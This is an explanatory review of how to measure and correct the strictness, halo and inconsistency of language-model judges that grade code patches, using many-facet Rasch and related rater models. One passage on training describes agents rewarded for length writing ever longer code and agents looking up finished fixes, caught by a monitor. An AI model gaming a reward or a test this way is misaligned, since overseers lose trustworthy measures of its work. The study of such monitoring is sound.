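# Modeling rater bias when language models grade code written by other models

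## Grading code with a language model: what goes in and what comes out

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text, including source code, to continue a text or carry out an instruction. A model that uses tools to open files and run commands can work through a programming task on its own, and is then called a coding agent. It usually submits a patch, which is a proposed change to existing code. Increasingly, a second language model decides whether the patch is good enough. In the study of grading, a rater is whoever assigns the grade, whether human or model. A judge is a language model acting as a rater.

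Schools and examination boards have dealt with fallible raters for much longer. In *Rater effects*, Eckes (2017) traces the concern to 1890, when Francis Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations. An essay's mark depends partly on who grades it. Researchers in educational measurement have since built statistical models that estimate such differences between raters from the marks themselves and remove them from the result. The best known, the many-facet Rasch model, treats each mark as the joint effect of the work's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the rater's strictness.

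### One patch, from issue to verdict

One issue (a bug report or feature request) for Django, a Python framework for building websites, is a request to change how Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line program. Django should use Python's subprocess.run function and pass the password in an environment variable, PGPASSWORD. The function accepts only text as the variable's value, so the official fix first converts the password to text. A coding agent wrote a patch that sets the variable without this conversion. The patch works if the password is the word "secret" but fails if it is a number. The supplied test tries only "secret", so the patch passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted 25 agent patches with this same gap, all of which pass the supplied test and fail a new one that tries other kinds of password.

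*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes in full one way to have a judge grade such a patch. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, a company whose software runs this kind of review before every push of new code. Their judge, one of three Claude models, gets the exact issue text and a copy of the Django code from before the fix, with the patch applied as a single anonymous change. It can read files, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It has no internet access and cannot see the official fix, the scoring tests or anything the coding agent wrote about its work. The prompt tells the judge to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Complaints about style or speed go into the feedback but are not grounds for rejection. The judge returns a block in a fixed format with the word pass or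 fail, the feedback and a list of findings. Its verdict on the PostgreSQL patch would depend largely on whether it thinks of a password that is not text.

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria that each get their own score. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, let one model explore the code and write the rubric for the task at hand. Every criterion carries a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A second model then reads the patch, without running it, and gives each criterion a 1 or a 0. With weight *w* and score *s* for criterion *i*, the patch as a whole gets

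S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

which lies between 0 and 1. An invented rubric for the PostgreSQL patch might have three criteria: it calls subprocess.run (weight 3), it turns the password into text (weight 3), it changes no unrelated files (weight 1). The faulty patch meets the first and the last and scores 4/7, about 0.57.

Raghavendra and colleagues describe an agent's patch for Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which could crash when saving a chart that contained a small inset chart. The patch returned a box of zero size whenever the drawing component was missing. This stopped the crash and passed every test, but the program then lost the inset's correct position. The rubric had a criterion on the inset's position and size, and the patch scored low.

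### Three forms of verdict

Shen and colleagues' judge gives a pass/fail verdict, which is what a decision about merging needs. Other judges give a score on a scale, such as the weighted rubric score. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a simpler score, in which the judge rates from 1 to 5 how closely a patch resembles a model-written reference patch. Scores make it possible to rank patches, so the same researchers had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-32B attempt each task 16 times and kept the patch with the highest rubric score. The patches chosen this way solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 22.6% for patches picked at random and 51.4% for patches picked using the benchmark's own tests, which is the best possible choice.

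The last form is a choice between two candidates. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, show a judge two pieces of code, one of which is known to be better, and ask it to name the better one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodeJudgeBench*, test 26 judges this way. A choice can help when raters differ in strictness, because a judge that marks everything down marks both candidates down and should still prefer the same one. But both candidates may be wrong, and the order in which they appear becomes a new source of error.

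### Where the grades go

The most familiar use is reviewing code before it is merged. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company runs a team of model reviewers on nearly every pull request, the formal proposal to merge a patch. Some agents look for bugs in parallel, a further step checks their findings, and the results appear as comments on the code. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system leaves approval to a person. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* adds that a review does not block a merge either, so this judge's output is advice. Trust My Bot's gate has more power, and the workflows that Zhao and colleagues describe include judges that accept a patch for merging or pass it up to a human.

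Judges also supply the reward when developers train coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever scored highly, including anything the judge scored highly by mistake. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives an example. Judges that graded web pages from source code and screenshots rewarded length, and the model being trained wrote longer and longer code. This did not happen with a judge that graded recordings of the page in use, with clicks and keystrokes performed in a real browser.

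The same team monitors agents during training. An automated monitor checks each attempt's log for signs that the agent looked up the finished fix instead of working it out, and a model reviewer reads samples of the logs to find new tricks to add to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests and also tripped the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. Both figures count only what the monitor flagged, so they would miss any tricks not on its list.

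Finally, researchers use grades to compare coding agents. The Qwen Team used a rubric judge to rank eight models on 671 web-development tasks that averaged 25.9 checklist items each.

### Why tests do not make judges unnecessary

Unlike an essay, code can be run, so tests seem like the obvious replacement for opinion. The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent an issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent's patch must pass two sets of hidden tests, one that fails until the issue is solved and one that checks that nothing else broke. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500.

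Even so, some wrong patches pass the tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a share of 26.8%, using a method that searches for any test that the official fix passes and the agent's patch fails. This standard is demanding because two correct fixes can differ on inputs that the issue never mentions.

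Tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The rate for the whole benchmark may well be lower, because OpenAI chose tasks its model struggled with. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, both because of these faults and because the models it tested could reproduce parts of the official fixes from memory. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew that recommendation in July, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

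Even with better tests, a judge would still be useful, because much of what matters in a patch never shows in a test result. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) lists code quality and readability among the things that developers weigh heavily and most benchmarks ignore, and the team adds rewards for coding style when it trains its own model. New patches in daily work also often have no hidden test. Somebody would have to write one and set up an environment to run it before it could replace anyone's judgment.

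### What a grade can be checked against

Checking whether a judge is right requires a reference label for each patch, meaning an outcome that comes from a source other than the judge. Supplied tests are the easiest source to use, but they have the faults just described.

Strengthened tests catch more faulty code, and Yu and colleagues create them in two stages. First, a model writes tests for code that matters to the fix but that existing tests never run. Then a model writes deliberately faulty versions of the official fix that still pass every test, and adds tests to catch them. The danger is that the new tests require every detail of the official fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks when they inspected their work, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

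The strengthened tests still mislabelled some patches. Shen and colleagues took 90 Django patches labelled by these tests and rechecked every label against written rules. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, mostly because a test required something like a particular wording for a message, and three went from correct to wrong. They rechecked all 90 because checking only the labels that a judge disputes can only produce corrections that favour the judge. There is more serious doubt about the 55 patches whose final label was "wrong". A model coder found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for just 6 of them, and found no such requirement for 32. The coder was one of the models under test, so its opinion is weak evidence, but the problem is real. Even the PostgreSQL patch is open to argument, since the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention passwords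 that are numbers.

Expert review can settle such questions, but it is expensive. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task and form an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in the automated analysis. Experts are also raters, and they have their own biases.

### Two error rates and one index

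With reference labels in hand, a pass/fail judge can go wrong in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct patches that it fails. Take 100 patches with invented numbers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong patches | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The judge accepts 16 of the 40 wrong patches, a false acceptance rate of 40%, and rejects 6 of the 60 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. The Youden index is the acceptance rate on correct patches minus the acceptance rate on wrong ones, here 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts every patch scores 0, even though it would be right about 60 of these 100 patches, so plain accuracy is misleading when most patches are correct.

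The index does not show which way a judge errs. A second judge with the two rates swapped, passing 10% of the wrong patches and failing 40% of the correct ones, also has an index of 0.50. This judge is far stricter, and a team would use it quite differently. Of the 70 patches that the first judge passes, 54 are correct. The second passes only 40, of which 36 are correct, and it rejects 24 correct patches. Shen and colleagues' judges resemble the first, with few false rejections and a false acceptance rate that never fell below 45%.

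### Severity, halo and central tendency

Researchers who study human raters have named the habits behind such numbers. Severity is a rater's tendency to score the same work lower than other raters do, or lower than a reference score, as when one reviewer rejects every patch that lacks a new test and a colleague approves the same patches. Halo is similarity among a rater's scores on separate criteria beyond what the work itself explains. For example, a reviewer might mark a patch down for readability because its variable names are clumsy, then mark it down for correctness too, even though it computes the right result. Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the scale, as when a reviewer gives nearly every patch a 3 out of 5, whether it is excellent or broken. Eckes also describes raters whose severity changes with some feature of the case. For a language model judge, that feature might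 be which model wrote the code.

The form of the verdict limits which rater biases one can detect. Detecting a halo effect requires scores on several criteria, and detecting central tendency requires a scale with a middle. Asking the grader to choose between two pieces of code hides its severity almost completely.

The choice of comparison also matters. Eckes distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares a rater with the other raters, from an external one, which compares it with trusted scores. The internal frame needs no reference labels, but raters can agree closely and all be wrong. If five judges all fail to consider a numeric password, they will pass the PostgreSQL patch, and comparing their grades will not reveal the error.

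Can models made for human graders find these biases in judges of code, and remove them? And how many reference labels would that take?

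## The many-facet Rasch model, step by step

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for tests with right-or-wrong answers. The difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer. In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended the model to include the rater, the person who marks the answers. Most researchers who have modeled raters since then have either extended Linacre's version or argued against it.

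Both models work in logits. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a logit of 0. One logit corresponds to a probability of 0.73, two to 0.88 and three to 0.95, while −1 corresponds to 0.27. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Logits have no upper or lower limit, unlike probabilities, so the model can add and subtract quality, difficulty and strictness freely.

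### The formula

For patch n, criterion i, rater j and score category k, the many-facet Rasch model is

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left side compares two neighbouring scores. It is the log-odds that the rater gives a k rather than a k − 1. The terms on the right are:

- θₙ, the quality of patch n. The higher it is, the more likely a high score becomes.
- δᵢ, the difficulty of criterion i. "Handles unusual input" is probably harder to satisfy than "changes no unrelated files".
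- αⱼ, the severity of rater j. A strict rater has a positive value, a lenient one a negative value.
- τₖ, the threshold of category k, meaning how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. Going from 3 to 4 may take more than going from 1 to 2.

All four terms are in logits, so a judge who is one logit stricter lowers a patch's chances of a higher score exactly as much as a criterion that is one logit harder. θ is usually a student's proficiency in Linacre's setting, but here it is the quality of a patch as implied by the raters' scores alone, without any test results.

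Researchers have begun to apply the model to AI. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use it to separate the quality of AI output from the habits of the people who rate it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to human and model ratings of text summaries. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fit it to ratings by nine language models of how hateful social media comments were. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the same formula for work-sample tests and cites frameworks that treat an automated rater like any other rater and require evidence of its severity and fairness. None of these applications involves grading patches.

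### Two worked examples

With a pass/fail verdict there is a single threshold, which the usual convention sets to zero. Take a patch with a quality of 0.5 logits and a criterion of difficulty 0, and give it to three judges:

| Severity of the judge | Log-odds of a pass | Odds | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| +1 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

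The patch will probably pass with the lenient judge and probably fail with the strict one. Severity matters most for borderline work. It makes little difference to an excellent patch at 4 logits, whose probabilities of passing are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95.

Severity also explains how two judges can have the same Youden index and err in opposite directions. Suppose all correct patches sit at 1.5 logits and all wrong ones at −0.5. A judge with severity 0 then passes 82% of the correct patches and 38% of the wrong ones. A judge with severity +1 passes 62% and 18%. Both have an index of 0.44, but the stricter judge rejects more patches of both kinds.

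On a scale from 0 to 4 with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the same patch at 0.5 logits has log-odds of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four steps up the scale when graded by the judge with severity 0. Adding these one at a time, starting from 0, gives totals of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 2 for the five scores. The probability of each score is e raised to its total, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the five totals. The expected score is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its probability.

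| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 2.46 |
| Severity +1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.54 |

One logit of severity lowers this patch's score by about 0.9 points. It would lower the score of the patch at 4 logits by only 0.13 points, because that score is already near the top of the scale. Adding a strict judge's average shortfall to every score therefore gives the wrong correction near the ends of the scale.

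### Getting the numbers out of the grades

All anyone observes is the grades, so the patch qualities and the severities have to come out of the same data. It is easiest to see how this can work with two judges. Say that judges A and B each pass or fail the same 100 patches. They agree on 60. A passes 30 that B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails. For a patch of quality θ, the odds of "A passes, B fails" against the reverse are

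e^(θ − α_A) / e^(θ − α_B) = e^(α_B − α_A)

and θ has dropped out. The difference in severity is therefore the logarithm of 30/10, or 1.10 logits, whether the patches were mostly good or mostly bad. It took no reference labels to find this. Rasch researchers call the property invariance, and it holds only as far as the data fit the model.

Larger panels need a computer program, such as Linacre's Facets. His help page for it, Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, explains that the program starts with rough estimates, calculates the total score they imply for each patch, criterion and rater, and adjusts them until the expected and actual totals agree. A judge's estimated severity depends on that judge's ratings only through the totals, so a judge who passes 30 good patches and a judge who passes 30 bad ones, out of the same 100, will get exactly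 the same severity.

Adding 1 to the quality of every patch and 1 to the severity of every rater leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The grades alone cannot distinguish between these two solutions, so the analyst must also add a constraint. Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), sets the average severity of the raters and the average difficulty of the criteria to zero, makes the thresholds sum to zero, and leaves the quality of the works being graded unconstrained.

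Under this convention, a severity of zero means "as strict as this panel on average". If every judge on a panel is far too lenient, their severities will still average zero. The alternative is to use anchors, which are works whose quality the analyst fixes in advance at a trusted value. Facets treats an anchor like any other work but never adjusts its value. Sachdeva and Boudol anchored comments and survey questions that human raters had already placed on the scale, so a model's severity measured how strict it was by human standards.

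### Why raters need patches in common

The two-judge calculation works because both judges graded the same patches. If judges A and B grade only Django patches while C and D grade only Matplotlib patches, and A and B give lower scores, we can't tell from the grades whether A and B are stricter or the Django patches are worse.

The remedy is a connected design, in which a chain of shared works links every rater to every other. In the Council of Europe chapter's example with four raters and ten examinees, a single examinee graded by all four is enough to connect them. Another design in the same example collects more grades but splits the raters into two pairs with no examinees in common, so their severities cannot be compared across the pairs. In Eckes's real data, from a writing exam with 18 raters, one rater graded two of the essays graded by each of the other 17. Without that rater, the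 panel would have split into three unconnected groups.

The Rasch model can otherwise be fitted with missing grades, since it uses only the grades that exist. A team using model judges may be able to afford having every judge grade every patch, which exam boards can rarely do with people. A team that assigns a different judge to each repository would still have the problem.

Even in a connected design, estimates based on few ratings are imprecise. In Eckes's data, a rater with 204 ratings had a standard error of 0.15 logits, and one with 60 ratings had 0.30. Linacre's rule of thumb is at least 30 observations for each rater, work or criterion and at least 10 for each scoring category. Individual works usually have far fewer than 30, and an essay with six ratings had a standard error of about 0.8 logits.

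### Severity-adjusted scores

Once the program has estimated a patch's quality, it can calculate the score the patch would get from a rater of average severity on a criterion of average difficulty. Rasch researchers call this a fair score or fair average. The patch in the example above might average 1.54 because only the strict judge graded it, but its fair score would be 2.46.

In Eckes's exam, the most severe rater was still 4.64 logits stricter than the most lenient after extensive training, a gap almost a third as wide as the range among examinees. Examinee 111 happened to get the two strictest raters and averaged 4.33 on a scale from 2 to 5, which rounds to level 4. The fair score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Another examinee got one very strict and one very lenient rater, and their errors cancelled out. Adjusting for rater severity changed the level of 53 examinees, 17.3% of the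 sample.

These corrections are uncertain. Examinee 111's estimated proficiency was 5.38 logits with a standard error of 0.81, and level 5 begins at 3.76, exactly two standard errors lower. The promotion is probably right, but some of the other 52 must have been less certain. A fair score also corrects only towards the panel's average. Eckes notes that if the whole panel is too harsh or too lenient, somebody has to supply benchmark ratings.

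### Residuals, infit and outfit

The model predicts a score for every combination of patch, criterion and rater. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Dividing it by the standard deviation the model expects for that score gives the standardized residual, which shows whether the gap is large. For the judge with severity 0, the model predicts a score of 2.46 on the example patch, with a standard deviation of 0.94. If the judge gives the patch a 0, the standardized residual is −2.6. Analysts usually look closely at values above 2 or below −2.

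A rater's outfit statistic is the average of its squared standardized residuals. Infit averages the same squared residuals but weights each by its score's predicted variance under the Rasch model, so unexpected scores on very easy or very hard patches count for less. Both statistics should be near 1.

In an invented example, a judge gives 20 verdicts on patches that had an even chance of passing, each with a squared residual of 1, and then fails one patch that had a 98% chance of passing. That last verdict has a squared residual of 49, which raises the judge's outfit to 3.29 but its infit only to 1.19. High outfit with normal infit therefore suggests a few very unexpected verdicts from an otherwise steady judge, while high infit suggests that the judge is erratic in general.

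Linacre considers fit values between 0.5 and 1.5 useful for measurement, and others prefer 0.7 to 1.3. Eckes's 18 raters ranged from 0.75 to 1.39 on infit. Values well below 1 mean a rater's scores vary less than the model predicts. This can point to central tendency or halo, and with human raters, it can also mean that two of them conferred.

When models judge code, a misfitting rater may be the best one on the panel. Suppose that nine judges pass the PostgreSQL patch from the previous section, while the tenth tests it with a numeric password and fails the patch. The nine passing verdicts raise the patch's estimated quality, so the tenth verdict leaves a large residual. If that judge regularly finds faults that the others miss, its fit statistics will be poor. Fit statistics measure how predictable a rater is given the rest of the panel, so a team needs some reference labels to determine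 whether an unpredictable judge is a bad one.

### What the model takes for granted

The formula only adds and subtracts, so a judge who is one logit stricter than another must be one logit stricter on every patch and every criterion. A judge who is harsh about readability and lenient about correctness violates this assumption. All judges also share the same thresholds, so the model cannot represent a judge who is unusually reluctant to give a 4.

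The model also assumes that every rater is equally consistent, which is a more serious matter for code. In the earlier example, the correct patches are at 1.5 logits and the wrong ones at −0.5, so a judge of severity 0 passes 82% and 38% of them. A judge who responds only half as strongly to quality, so that each of those logits is halved, passes 68% of the correct patches and 44% of the wrong ones, and the Youden index drops from 0.44 to 0.24. But on an even mix the two judges pass 60% and 56% of all patches, so the standard model would give them almost the same severity. It has no parameter for the ability to tell good code from bad, which is what a team most wants to know about a judge. The difference between the two judges would appear only in the fit statistics.

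The last assumption is that grades are independent once the model has accounted for the patch, the criterion and the raters, so knowing one grade should not help predict another. According to Winsteps, raters should act as independent experts and not as "scoring machines", although Linacre concedes that administrators want scoring machines in most essay grading. A language model is much closer to a scoring machine. Running the same judge five times on a patch produces five grades, but if the judge misreads the issue in the same way each time, they amount to only one opinion. The Rasch model would count them as five and report too small a margin of error.

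### Relaxing the assumptions

Researchers have loosened each of these assumptions, usually by giving raters more parameters. The simplest addition is an interaction term:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − γⱼₘ

Here m is a group of patches, authors or criteria, and γⱼₘ is the extra severity of rater j towards that group. If m stands for the model that wrote the code, the term can express a judge's preference for code written by the same model. Sachdeva and Boudol used one term for each pairing of nine models with ten survey questions, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. In Eckes's exam, 18.5% of rater-criterion pairings had a test statistic of at least 2 in absolute value, compared with 3.9% of rater-examinee pairings. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so these raters' severity varied across criteria, but they showed little sign of favouring particular examinees.

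Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* explains two ways to estimate an interaction term in Facets. The program can report the interactions without changing the other estimates, which only detects bias, or it can estimate everything together, which also corrects the measures of the works for that bias. Either way, an interaction term picks up only differences between raters. If every judge is equally generous to one coding agent, the model's estimates will make that agent's code look better than it is. Eckes had the same problem when he tested for gender bias. Women's essays scored higher, and he had to rely on earlier research about verbal ability to argue that the gap was real.

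Giving each rater its own thresholds, τⱼₖ instead of τₖ, lets the model account for raters that use the scale differently. These thresholds can reveal a rater that rarely leaves the middle categories, a tendency that some later models represent with a single centrality parameter. Estimating them takes more data, because the rule of ten observations per category now applies to each rater separately.

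Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, go further and add the missing parameter for consistency. In the notation used here, and leaving out a similar multiplier that they give each task, the model becomes

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = φⱼ(θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τⱼₖ)

where φⱼ is the rater's discrimination. The judge who responded half as strongly to quality has a φ of 0.5. So many parameters make the usual estimation method unstable, so Uto and Ueno use a Bayesian one, which starts from a mild assumption about each parameter (here, that it probably lies within a unit or two of zero) and updates it with the data.

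The model was tested on simulated grades from 10 raters for 30 examinees with 5 tasks each. When half of the grades from six of the raters were replaced with random ones, the typical error in estimated ability was 0.18 with this model and 0.26 with a model that had rater-specific thresholds but no discrimination parameter. When the simulation instead included only two raters who overused certain categories and no erratic raters, the simpler model did slightly better, with an error of 0.125 against 0.129. An extra parameter improves the estimates only if it removes more error than it adds by leaving less data to estimate each parameter.

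Random grades are also easier to detect than some other bad grades. In a second experiment, Uto and Ueno asked three people to grade essays after reading each for at most 15 seconds. They expected low consistency, but the consistency estimates were unremarkable. A judge that skims every patch in the same way could likewise have an acceptable φ.

The independence assumption needs a different fix. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) noticed in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* that when θ stands for a student's proficiency and several raters grade the same answers, the standard model's margin of error for θ shrinks towards zero as more raters join, even though the student has answered no more questions. The same would happen with a coding agent. If a hundred judges grade ten of its patches, we may learn a great deal about those patches, but we still have only ten from which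 to judge the agent.

Their hierarchical rater model therefore has two stages. The agent's skill determines each patch's ideal rating, the score that a flawless use of the rubric would produce. Each rater then reports this ideal rating with some error. A table describes the error by giving the probability of each possible score for each ideal rating. More raters can make the estimates of the ideal ratings more precise, but the uncertainty that comes from having only ten patches remains. The model is closely related to generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores into components for examinees, tasks and raters.

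For pass/fail verdicts, the table of errors has two rows and two columns, with the false acceptance rate in the row for wrong patches and the false rejection rate in the row for correct ones. The hierarchical model therefore suits code well, since a patch is often either right or wrong. Without reference labels, though, the model must infer the ideal ratings from the raters, so it will treat an error they all make as the ideal rating. Uto and Ueno also object that each new piece of work adds another ideal rating to estimate, which makes the estimates less accurate.

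All the models so far treat each rater as unchanging. The traditional way to check for drift is to add an interaction between rater and time, which could show whether a software update has changed a model judge's severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, October 2026) lets a rater's severity change from one grade to the next, depending on the quality of the work graded just before. The average shift is ρⱼ times the quality of that previous work. With an invented ρ of 0.3, a rater becomes 0.6 logits stricter after an excellent patch (2 logits) and 0.6 logits more lenient after a poor one (−2 logits). An otherwise average judge would then pass the borderline patch from the first example with probability 0.48 after the excellent patch and 0.75 after the poor one.

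The same model lets discrimination rise and fall over a session, as raters warm up and then tire. It also gives each examinee a separate adjustment on each criterion, which, much like the ideal ratings, stops extra raters from producing false precision. Mignemi and colleagues apply the model to smell tests and to assessments of health-care professionals. A judge that starts a new session for every patch has no previous patch to compare with, so this kind of order effect should arise only when a team puts several patches into one session.

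### Which should give way, the data or the model?

Linacre disagrees that the model with the most realistic assumptions is the best one. He writes on the Winsteps page that statisticians tend to believe that the data are the truth and that their job is to find a model to explain them. In the Rasch tradition, "the latent variable is the truth", and grades that do not fit the model give a distorted picture of it. Those grades may still reveal something important, such as a mistake in the scoring key, so analysts investigate them instead of adding a parameter. Sachdeva and Boudol apply the same approach to language models, treating poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured.

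The argument for this strictness is invariance. In the two-judge calculation, θ cancelled because both judges responded to quality with the same strength. If their values of φ differ, θ no longer cancels, and the estimated difference between the judges depends on which patches they graded. The total number of passes is also no longer enough to score a patch. Two patches with the same total from the same judges can get different scores depending on which judges passed them, which is hard to explain to someone whose patch scored lower.

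Researchers in item response theory, the broader field in which Uto and Ueno work, reply that raters do differ in consistency and that ignoring this makes the scores less accurate. Uto and Ueno's simulation supports this, at least for random errors. Linacre has been open to some of the newer ideas. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, a comment on an early version of the hierarchical model, he suggested that a doctoral student might develop a "truly measurement-based" version.

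In practice, the two models differ in how they treat a code judge that keeps disagreeing with the rest of the panel. A Rasch analysis flags the judge, and a person then has to find out why it disagrees. A model with discrimination parameters automatically gives the judge less weight, which helps if it is guessing but does harm if it is the only one that tried a numeric password. That favours the Rasch approach of investigating before adjusting, at least while a panel is new. But exam boards had to argue about which approach to use partly because an essay has no correct score to compare with. With code, a team can set aside some patches with good reference labels and check which model's adjusted scores predict those labels better.

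## Severity: how strict or lenient model judges of code are

The most thorough measurement of severity in model judges comes from essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models from four providers grade 2,377 student essays three times each. 977 of them were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained people had already graded independently. One judge graded only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access partway through. The study made about 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

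Every judge graded the same ENEM essays, so a judge's average score reflects its severity. Ranking the judges by these averages gave the same order as the many-facet Rasch model. This agreement is reassuring because the data fit the model badly. Infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, probably because the five scores a judge writes in one answer are not independent.

The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. That is a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, or 2.72 logits. The other ten judges were also stricter than the human graders. The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about the graders. Official examiners might be stricter or more lenient, but that would not change the gap between the judges.

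On the English essays, the two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1.0% of the scale, while the eleven judges spanned 15% to 33% of it. The judges also varied 8 to 15 times as much on a more comparable measure, which is needed because eleven judges would be expected to spread wider than two people. Trained people don't always agree this closely, as Eckes's writing exam showed.

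### Why correlation misses severity

Teams usually choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. All 12 correlations on the ENEM essays fell between .47 and .56. The strictest judge had a correlation of .53 and the most lenient had .50, so a team that looked only at correlation would think the two were interchangeable.

Correlation doesn't measure severity, because calculating it involves subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. Suppose a person gives three essays 400, 600 and 800 points. One judge gives them 430, 630 and 830, and another gives them 211, 411 and 611. Both judges correlate perfectly with the person. But if the pass mark is 600, the first judge passes the same two essays as the person and the second passes only one. In the real data, Amazon's Nova Lite was 148 points too strict on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of essays would have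 passed on the human score and failed on Nova Lite's.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the ranking of the judges. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by agreement with the human scores before and after the subtraction. Agreement here means quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike correlation, usually drops when a judge is consistently too strict. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was only .029 and differences of up to .107 could have arisen by chance, so the test did not show that severity changes the ranking. It could have missed a real effect, because all 12 kappas lay between .18 and .38 and it could only have detected reversals larger than about .11.

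A judge's severity matters a great deal when code has to meet a pass mark, as it does when a team decides whether to merge a patch. It may matter little when the team only wants to know which judge is best at ranking code.

### Judges that reject correct code

Early evidence suggests that model judges of code are too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of short Python programs from three benchmarks and asked whether each program met a written requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

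GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs in the HumanEval benchmark with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. Most of the other models also became stricter when asked to explain their judgment and repair the code, though Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval when asked only to explain. In 48.2% of the explanations for rejecting correct code, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1%, the reason was a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

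These figures are only as good as the labels, and Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found serious problems with them. The checking code for one benchmark, MBPP, defined its tests but never ran them. Its 533 pairs covered only 91 different tasks, so one faulty "correct" program could count against a judge several times. Farrag removed programs whose labels failed stronger tests and repeated the experiment with six newer models, adding Java. A later search for inputs that break the remaining "correct" programs found 79 more that were defective. The share of supposedly correct programs that the judges rejected changed as follows:

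| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels after the later search | 3.7% | 5.9% |

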